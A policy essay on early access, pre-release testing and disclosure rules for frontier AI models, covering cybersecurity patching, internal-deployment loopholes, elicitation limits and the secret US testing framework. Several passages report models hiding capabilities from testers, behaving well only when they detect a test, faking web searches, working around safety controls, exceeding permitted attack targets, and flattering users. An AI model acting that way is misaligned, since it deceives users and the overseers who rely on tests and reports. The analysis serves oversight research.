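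Microsoft's customers then have to install the fixes. Security teams often test each update first in case it breaks other software, and the huge batches strain them. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra advised them to start with the 26 Microsoft flaws that the US government listed as already exploited. That is sensible advice for an overworked team, but early access is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers exploit them.

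AI could also help with the repairs. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to coordinate with volunteers. Their use of a public model complicates the case for early access over release.

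The patches also have to work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models on fixing six serious and complex flaws, using the versions of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic give to approved defenders. Most attempts failed. A patch might block one route to a flaw and leave another open, or pass the tests without removing the cause. The results suggest that skilled engineers will remain a bottleneck in fixing the most dangerous flaws, though six hard cases don't show how well AI handles routine repairs.

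### Who gets in, and what they gain

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. By June it had given about 200 organisations early access. This protects far more than those 200, because a fix to Windows protects every hospital that installs it. But a hospital also has its own network, old equipment and badly configured accounts, which Microsoft can't fix.

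Organisations outside the United States have had less reliable access. The June group came from more than 15 countries, but after the American export controls that month, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A power company outside the US that had built its security work around the model could not count on keeping access.

The companies decide who counts as a defender, though the US government has a growing say. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large firms are better at lobbying than small ones, so a company that responds to whoever asks most persistently will tend to miss the weakest defenders. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over such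 projects. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals.

Partners may also gain a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early experience with Mythos could help them beat competitors that Anthropic left out. The August plan to build Mythos 5 into partners' products makes this more likely, although it would also let their customers benefit. Because Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, partners could also learn a lot about the next generation of AI, even if they use it only for security. These advantages are a reason to admit more firms, and to admit competitors at the same time.

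### How long does the head start last?

On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra sooner than that, on 3 September, five months after Glasswing started. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could break into a harder simulated network than the one Mythos Preview had solved in April. OpenAI's safeguards kept most users from using that ability, so defenders' head start had shrunk but not ended.

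Defenders' head start would end much more abruptly if someone published the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, because users could then remove its safeguards. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, which suggests that a Chinese developer could match Mythos Preview between about August and December 2026. That estimate is for AI in general, and a developer that matched Mythos might not publish the weights. Even so, the plausible dates are months away at most, while the queue of open-source repairs would take years to clear.

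An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticises strategies that restrict access because they depend on a single chokepoint, and argues for spreading defences across society. Toner would agree with much of this, as she wants only a short delay. The criticism is strongest if companies treat the restriction as the defence. A year of early access for 200 organisations won't protect other organisations unless those others get repairs, tools and people who can install them.

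### Biology, work and education

Early access suits computer security unusually well because the model that finds a flaw can also help fix it, and a single vendor can send the fix to millions of machines. When it goes smoothly, the process can take only a few days.

Biology has no equivalent of a software update. If a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, scientists with early access might identify the threat and start designing a treatment, but people would still have to test and manufacture it, which takes much longer than writing a patch. Most of the measures Toner suggests, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, depend more on money and rules than on access to a model. Anthropic gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification programme. They can use it for research that the public version blocks, but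 this does not in itself close a weakness before an attacker can use it.

It is hard to say who the defenders are in the labour market. Suppose a company gave an unreleased model to a few large accounting firms so that they could prepare. The firms might retrain their staff, or use the model to undercut smaller firms and employ fewer people. Accountants elsewhere would learn about the model when they lost clients. Giving it to a labour ministry or a trade union would be fairer and might produce better forecasts, but neither could retrain a profession on its own.

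Education is a little closer to software, because a few organisations set examinations for very large numbers of students. An examination board with early access could find out which coursework a model can complete, and redesign that coursework before the model goes on sale. Teachers would still need to work out how to teach students who have the model at home, and they can't learn much about that while only the examination board can use the model.

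## Does the warning come early enough, and does it cover unreleased models?

The value of a warning depends on its lead time, which runs from the warning to when the danger arrives, and on the response time, which is how long the recipient needs to act. If a response takes longer than the lead time, the warning comes too late for it, though a quicker response may still help. An examination board that gets a model a month early could rewrite a coursework task, but probably not a whole syllabus. A hospital might disconnect an old server from the internet within a day but need years to replace it.

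Supporters of disclosure think governments and defenders can get enough lead time without public release. Critics reply that most reporting duties start at or near release, while the danger may start when a company's own staff begin using the model.

### When does the danger begin?

METR argued in January 2025 that a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model that staff have already used for weeks. Crash-testing cars before sale makes sense because the main risk is to the customer. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it. Somebody could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its makers never intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers.

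Theft can happen even earlier, because thieves can steal a model's weights for as long as the company stores them, even if it takes the model off sale or stops its staff from using it. METR wants companies to forecast what their next models will be able to do and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely. It still considers testing before release necessary, but not enough.

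The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this argument. One of the OpenAI models involved was unreleased, so delaying its release could not have protected Hugging Face.

The same warning can be early for one danger and late for another. Defenders have time to prepare for criminal misuse until criminals get a comparable model through release, theft or a rival developer. But for dangers inside the company, a warning sent after internal use begins leaves no time to prepare.

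### A timeline from day 0

Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on day 0. The company plans to give trusted partners access on day 60 and release the model to the public on day 90. It has signed the EU Code and counts as a large developer in California.

| Mechanism | First warning | Who receives it | If the model never leaves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Probably before day 0, during training | European Commission | Probably still due, though the Act's coverage is disputed |
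| EU risk forecast | Before day 0, if the company predicted well | AI Office | Still required, but need not identify the model |
| Evaluators inside the company | From day 0, if their agreement covers the model | The evaluators, then anyone they may tell | Still possible, but voluntary |
| US government testing | Day 30, or earlier if the company asks whether the model qualifies | The NSA and other agencies | No set date for access |
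| Trusted-partner access | Day 60 | Selected organisations | None |
| California transparency report | Probably day 60 | The public | Not due |
| California internal-use summary | By about day 90 | The state's emergency office | Still due, but need not name the model |
| EU Model Report | Day 90, or about day 111 with the permitted delay | AI Office | No due date |
| Public release | Day 90 | Everyone | None |

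The internal-use summary could arrive at any time in the first 90 days, depending on where day 0 falls in the company's reporting cycle. The average wait would be about 45 days. The table omits incident reports because they come after something has gone wrong.

Only the two EU documents are likely to reach officials before day 0, and the forecast would have to provide most of the useful lead time. If the company never releases the model, officials can still get some information, but the company does not have to publish a report on it.

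### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to check that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own systems. Staff then got an early version on 24 February.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
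|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic makes the model available to staff |
| 7 April | 42 | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected partners access |
| 2 June | 98 | Anthropic adds about 150 partner organisations |
| 9 June | 105 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for partners |
| 12 June | 108 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
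| 26 June | 122 | The department lets specific trusted partners use the models again |
| 30 June | 126 | The department lifts the controls on Fable 5 |

Even on day 105, the public couldn't try the cybersecurity ability that had led Anthropic to withhold the model. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a cybersecurity task, they route it to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

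Some officials probably knew about Mythos Preview before day 42, because Anthropic had given it to outside testers that included government organisations. California's law was in force, so the state may also have received a summary covering the model, but outsiders can't tell. Anthropic's own policy had a gap similar to the one in the laws. It required the company to update its regular risk report if it released a significantly more capable model, and the latest report covered no model stronger than Opus 4.6.

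The 42 days mattered because defenders had so many flaws to fix. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, 99% of the serious flaws it had found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model.

Their lead over attackers was also short. Anthropic had expected a rival to take another 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview.

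If partners had received Mythos Preview on the same day as Anthropic's staff, they would have had 65 days before that report instead of 23. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which needed time to test the model and arrange access. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards against misuse. Still, nearly two-thirds of the head start had passed before most defenders could use Mythos Preview.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

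A report that arrives on time still loses value as models improve. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* days, a report that is *t* days old understates current capability by a factor of

2^(t/d)

The time horizon is one measure that grows in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

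In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months, or about 143 days, since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated 8 months. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 7 months for its original set of tasks between 2019 and 2025. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the institute's February doubling time halved.

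| Age of report | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 2.35 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 90 days | 1.34 | 1.55 | 2.39 |
| 180 days | 1.80 | 2.39 | 5.72 |

Suppose a report correctly describes the best model as able to do two-hour cyber tasks. At the 4.7-month doubling pace, the best model would manage tasks of about 3.1 hours when California's next quarterly summary was due, and about 4.8 hours when the EU's next six-monthly update was due. A report that covers only public models can be behind on the day it is published. If internal models were two months ahead, it would understate the length of task the best model can do by a factor of about 1.34.

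Progress can also come in jumps. The UK institute found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed its February trend. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview came roughly seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 would have predicted. An accurate report on the best model available to Anthropic's staff on 23 February would have been badly out of date the next day.

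*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The formula uses only the doubling time, so if the 4.7-month figure were off by 10%, the 90-day factor would still be between about 1.5 and 1.6. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR biased the trend by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people.

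Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same step in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection. He compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in the companies' real work than the extrapolations predict. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than they predict.

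If Naam is right, a report on how well AI does research goes out of date more slowly than the table suggests. The table is probably more accurate for reports on hacking, where tasks more often have a clear goal and an attacker can keep trying.

The measurements also come late. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public. It added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May, 73 days after staff got the model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also draws on tests of public models.

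Outside review adds delay. On 5 November, METR published its doubts about Anthropic's August risk report. Those doubts concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier, and Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 in the meantime.

### The undisclosed-models loophole

The America First Policy Institute calls models known only to a company's staff "undisclosed models", and argues that both of the Trump administration's main actions in June failed to cover them. The export controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls. If so, foreign employees who couldn't use Mythos 5 might have been free to use a better model.

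The institute worries that a foreign government could steal such a model and gain better hacking tools than American officials have for defence. It also fears misuse by employees, particularly Chinese nationals. Officials can see very little of what some developers are doing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, founded by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model.

The loophole in Executive Order 14409 is a little narrower than the name suggests, because the Federal Register text lets a developer ask about a model still "under development". But the 30 days of government access are counted back from the planned date of partner access, so they have no start date if a company doesn't plan to give partners access.

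The simplest of the institute's three remedies is for the agencies to interpret "under development" broadly, so that companies in the voluntary scheme give officials access as soon as a model matches or beats the best one they already have. This would need no new order, but a company could still decline to take part.

The president could instead require companies to submit these models. That would close the loophole most completely, but the order sets up only a voluntary scheme, so the president would need another legal basis.

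The mildest remedy is a regular report, perhaps monthly, on the capabilities of each company's best undisclosed models. It could include benchmark scores, the computing power used to run the models and any security weaknesses. Officials could not use the models to search for software flaws, but they would at least know what existed. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow only about 16% between monthly reports, compared with 55% between quarterly ones.

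All three remedies would use the order's classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. This would stop a company from avoiding disclosure by altering a model slightly or insisting that the model will never be released. But because the benchmark is secret, officials would have to share it or run it often to find out whether a new model beat the old one. The institute also wants similar benchmarks for dangers other than hacking, such as biological weapons, once models become capable enough. None of the remedies would give the public any information.

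### Gaps in the state and European laws

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper had already found similar problems when they examined the laws in California, New York and the EU, along with a proposed federal act.

California and New York expect a large developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. That makes it hard to decide when such use begins, and a company could describe months of heavy use as an experiment.

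Recital 97 of the EU AI Act treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. No court has tested this provision, but Kwon and Casper think it covers most internal models, since staff usually need tools and software around a model to use it. If the Commission and the courts agreed, the Model Report might be due when internal use began, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the timeline. However, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the company's general Framework for such models.

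They also point out that companies keep changing internal models. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the model could be much more capable, even if no single change was large enough to report. A public model changes less often, because customers want it to behave predictably.

The hardest problem is that officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists, which also limits the AI Office's power to request reports. New York will require large developers to register every two years, which will identify the companies but not their models. The proposed federal act would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once the model left the company.

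Kwon and Casper consider starting a company's duties once it has used a set amount of computing power to run a model internally. A company would find this threshold harder to manipulate than a word like "extensively". But it could miss a dangerous model that staff used sparingly and cover a harmless one that they used heavily.

### What already reaches unreleased models

Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that some warnings already cover unreleased models. California's summaries address internal use, and the EU's forecasts concern models a company has not yet built. Evaluators have gone further by examining unreleased models directly.

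The best example is METR's study of Anthropic, from which forecasters learned something important about the company's unreleased models without needing to use them. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, and METR published its findings a week later. Within five days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought that in 2027 a company would probably have AI researchers good enough to replace all its human ones. Before the study, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

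But METR could do this only because Anthropic gave it access. A company with more to hide could refuse, and the law might not help. A company that has never released a model, like Safe Superintelligence, presumably earns much less than California's $500 million threshold, so it could build a very capable model without owing the state an internal-use summary.

Better records of dates would settle much of this dispute. For each frontier model, a company could eventually publish when training ended, when staff began using the model, when each government body first heard of it, and when partners and the public got access. If the law allows, California could start by disclosing only the date it first received a summary that covered Mythos Preview. A date in March would show that the state had some warning before the announcement, while a date after 7 April would mean officials could have learned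 of the model sooner from the news.

These records would show whether defenders were warned early enough to make repairs. Dangers that start inside a company require a warning before internal use, so the EU's forecasts matter most for these. The AI Office can test the forecasts by comparing when each company expected to reach its next risk tier with when it did.

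## Can testers find what millions of users find?

An early warning does little good if it is inaccurate. Government testers are few and may have a model for only days or weeks, while millions of people may later use it for things the testers never tried. Supporters of disclosure think a small expert team can still learn what matters. *Beware delaying public deployment* is more doubtful, and lists learning what AIs can really do as a benefit of full release. Who is right depends on what one wants to know: how dangerous a model is at its most capable, how often it fails, what people will use it for, or what happens when everyone has it.

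### How dangerous is the model at its best?

Testers try to draw out the most that a trained model can do, which is called elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques, such as giving the model tools like a command line, letting it make several attempts and keeping the best, or having copies of it criticise one another's work. According to the institute, such techniques can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training.

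A test gives only a lower bound on ability. A model that breaks into a network during a test can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that outsiders with more computing power, or just different hunches about a model's strengths, can get more out of it than its developer did. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version. According to *The Elicitation Game*, some abilities have been discovered long after a model's release.

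What testers find also depends on how much computing they use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. Newer models generally gained more from the extra computing, so a small fixed budget understates their abilities most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated time horizon for hacking from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, the institute's earlier cyber range, on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none could.

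Small token budgets can also hide how fast models are improving. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, UK AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. A report on hacking ability may therefore go out of date even faster than the 4.7-month estimate implies.

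Testers can increase the budget until the results stop improving, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau may come from the design of the test. The model might also be hiding what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model of testing, that an AI that can make every distinction its testers make can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model can't do something has to assume that it is cooperating. Different methods might expose the deception. For example, the paper predicts that adding random noise to a model's weights would make it give the answers it was concealing, but only someone with access to the weights can try this.

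Despite these limits, testers can study dangerous abilities much better than the public can, because public models refuse the relevant requests. Anthropic gives outside evaluators some versions of its models that are trained to refuse harmful requests and some that are not. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Users of Fable 5.1, the public version, can't properly check this, because its safeguards block such work. UK AISI tested the Astra models with the safeguards off and found that they could take over a simulated company network.

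Testers can sometimes also read a model's unedited reasoning, as METR did at four companies. The reasoning can show whether the model made an honest mistake or meant to deceive. Reading it may become less useful, though, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the company's best models at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

Testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, so critics can say that testers will miss abilities that the public would find. But *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* treats the same uncertainty as the best argument for restricting access, because a company that can't tell how much others will get out of a model has good reason to be careful about who uses it. The case for testing first is strongest for models with published weights, since the company can't monitor or withdraw them afterwards.

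### How many trials does it take to see a rare failure?

Ordinary use has a large advantage when a failure is rare. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives about 3/p when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The table compares testers who run 10,000 trials a day with a public service that handles a billion requests a day.

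| Failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Testers | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | Under a second |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 43 minutes |

These volumes are realistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues say that typical evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while the public sends billions a day.

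Failures in public use can go unreported, because a user may believe a subtly false answer, or notice the error and not report it. Testers inspect their results, and they can also look where failures are most likely. If a failure is 1,000 times more common when a tool breaks halfway through a task than in ordinary use, testers who break the tool on purpose need only about a thousandth as many trials to find it.

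Jones and colleagues found a way to forecast failures that never occur in the test. They estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model refuses it almost every time. The highest probability in a set of requests is usually greater when the set is larger. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of that highest probability shrinks by roughly the same factor.

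For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests works once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000. If the pattern holds, the worst of 10,000 will work about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A company could predict this even if its model had refused all 1,000 test requests.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to justify telling a company to fix something before release. But the method assumes that users will make the same kinds of requests as the testers, so it can't forecast failures in uses that nobody thought of.

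### Comparing forecasts with what happened

The best comparison of pre-release predictions with behaviour after release comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. They counted how often the new answers contained misbehaviour, then compared this with the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

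When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which OpenAI had used in its safety reports, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the tests were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted exact rates no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

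Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to mismatches between their simulation and the real ChatGPT service. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers through a different software pipeline from the live one, a mismatch they have since corrected.

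Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and a simulation run afterwards showed that the method would have caught it in advance. By the 3/p rule, about 8,500 realistic conversations would probably have been enough to find it if it occurred as often as it did in GPT-5.4. Testers can therefore miss a fairly common failure because their tests don't look much like ordinary use.

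Models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. If a model behaves well only when it takes a conversation for a test, users would be more likely than conventional testers to see it misbehave.

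Similar gaps appear outside OpenAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

The simulation also depends on recent conversations with a public model. OpenAI can test its next model this way because millions of people used the last one. If a company stopped releasing its best models, its record of how people use them would become outdated, and the forecasts would probably get worse.

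### Learning from failures in use

Limited internal use revealed the failures that OpenAI reported in July 2026. The company paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and found that improving a model's results on these tests also made it safer in use.

Two months later, OpenAI described a test based on the attack on Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

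In UK AISI's simulations, however, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct because the two tests used different situations. A test built from one incident is a good way to check whether a company has fixed that failure, but it is much less informative about the next one.

### Uses that nobody thought to test

Two weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a user reported using it to solve a cipher from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ones (prinz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*). *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of another user, Carter Leffer, who simply asked the model to try the unbroken messages on a website about Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model chose the most promising message, wrote its own software to simulate the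 machine and found the key.

Carter Church, an AI engineer, later used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. He finished in six hours and said he had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that since mid-September, people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on a list kept by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer. Some of them used Anthropic's models. Researchers had already been building specialised AI for this work, but the wave of solutions came when general-purpose models went on sale.

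OpenAI could have tried the same ciphers before release, since the lists were public, but it would have needed someone who knew about them and thought them worth trying. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) explains that a problem suits these models when experts have already identified it, the material is digitized, and people can clearly prove or disprove an answer. Ciphers fit this description well, as do problems in many other fields, but no testing team could know the unsolved problems in all of those fields.

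Early access for specialists would uncover some of these uses. Breen wants AI companies to work with groups of historians, which would be a good way to find problems worth solving. But a programme for historians would probably have left out Church, who works for a cybersecurity company. Public release is better for this kind of discovery because nobody has to guess in advance who will have a useful idea. It is just as hard to guess who will think of a harmful use, so companies still need to watch for misuse after testing.

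### Effects that appear only when many people use a model

Some effects don't exist until a model is in wide use. A job applicant who uses AI to write a better cover letter gains an advantage, but if every applicant does this, employers can tell little from the letters and have to choose people in some other way. Testers could measure how well the model writes letters without learning how employers would respond.

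The cipher solutions had a small effect of this kind. They excited Tomokiyo, but he had mixed feelings about how easily AI had solved such difficult problems. Another code-breaker told him, "I feel useless." A test could have shown that the model was good at code-breaking, but not how the hobby would change once anyone could break a cipher in an evening.

Economists and other researchers can forecast some of these effects from a report on what a model can do, and they can study earlier models. But they can check the forecasts only after many people have used the new model for long enough to change their habits.

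### Could larger trials narrow the difference?

A company can run a very large trial on its own staff. If 5,000 employees, with their AI agents, each made 200 requests a day, they would make 30 million in a month. That is enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 10 million requests. The company can also monitor internal use more closely than most customers would accept. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Astra and similar models, including their written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before internal use begins.

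This kind of monitoring already finds rare problems. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. A tester would need at least 30,000 realistic trials to have a good chance of seeing this behavior.

But employees of an AI company mostly use the model for coding and research, so the company would learn little from 30 million of their requests about how it talks to a lonely teenager or advises a farmer. AI research may also be the worst place to discover that a model is misaligned. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that internal use can help a company assess alignment, but favors using models in lower-stakes settings first.

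Trials with members of the public would cover more kinds of use, because the volunteers would include people with jobs and hobbies that the company's own testers don't have. If 20,000 volunteers each had ten conversations a day for a month, they would have 6 million conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 2 million conversations.

Trials still have to measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it. People often enjoy being agreed with, so asking more of them whether they liked the model might have given the same misleading answer. OpenAI withdrew the update and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,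 promised better evaluations and more ways for users to test models before release.

Government testers could also use the simulation method without seeing a company's private records. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is a small loss of accuracy for an outsider who would otherwise have no realistic conversations to test with. However, Williams and colleagues haven't shown that public chats work as well for AI agents, which take actions as well as talk. A newer collection with more examples of agents at work would help, but people can supply one only if they have capable agents to use.

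## Does a warning lead to action when few hear it or nobody can try the model?

Officials can receive an early and accurate warning about a model and still do nothing. But supporters of disclosure can argue that a few officials with legal powers may achieve more than millions of users without them. A confidential warning may reach people who can use the model and have the authority to act, but nobody else can tell whether they acted. Anyone can read a public warning, but people who can't try the model have to decide how much to believe the company.

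### The unpublished rules for American testing

The framework that Executive Order 14409 called for sets the terms on which the US government and trusted partners get early access to AI models. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials took invited companies through the text. These included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Officials told the companies that the White House would not publish the framework.

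The order classifies the benchmark for cyber capabilities, but not the framework. Nothing in the order requires publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, leaves out open models, and doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief from a nonprofit suing for the text, cites reporting that a developer's own employees would have only restricted access to a model during the government's 30-day review. If that is right, the framework would briefly limit the internal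 use that critics of delayed release consider the main danger. Outsiders can't check how strict the rule is, or whether it is in the final version.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the secrecy "baffling". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies the White House hadn't briefed might not volunteer their models, because they wouldn't know what they were agreeing to. A voluntary scheme with secret terms could therefore miss the lesser-known developers that officials know least about.

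Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, compared the White House AI framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to understand what counts as a violation and customers need to know that their bank must meet strong standards. The comparison supports publishing the rules but not every test result, since bank examiners keep much of what they find confidential. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that by early September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

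### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. It sued on 1 September. The group's main concern, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, is that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

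Protect Democracy wanted a quick answer because the records' value was "measured in weeks", according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). New models were already going through the review, and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. If the government released the text a year later, historians could still use it, but legislators and businesses would already have decided.

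The White House science office soon sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them redacted and learned little beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

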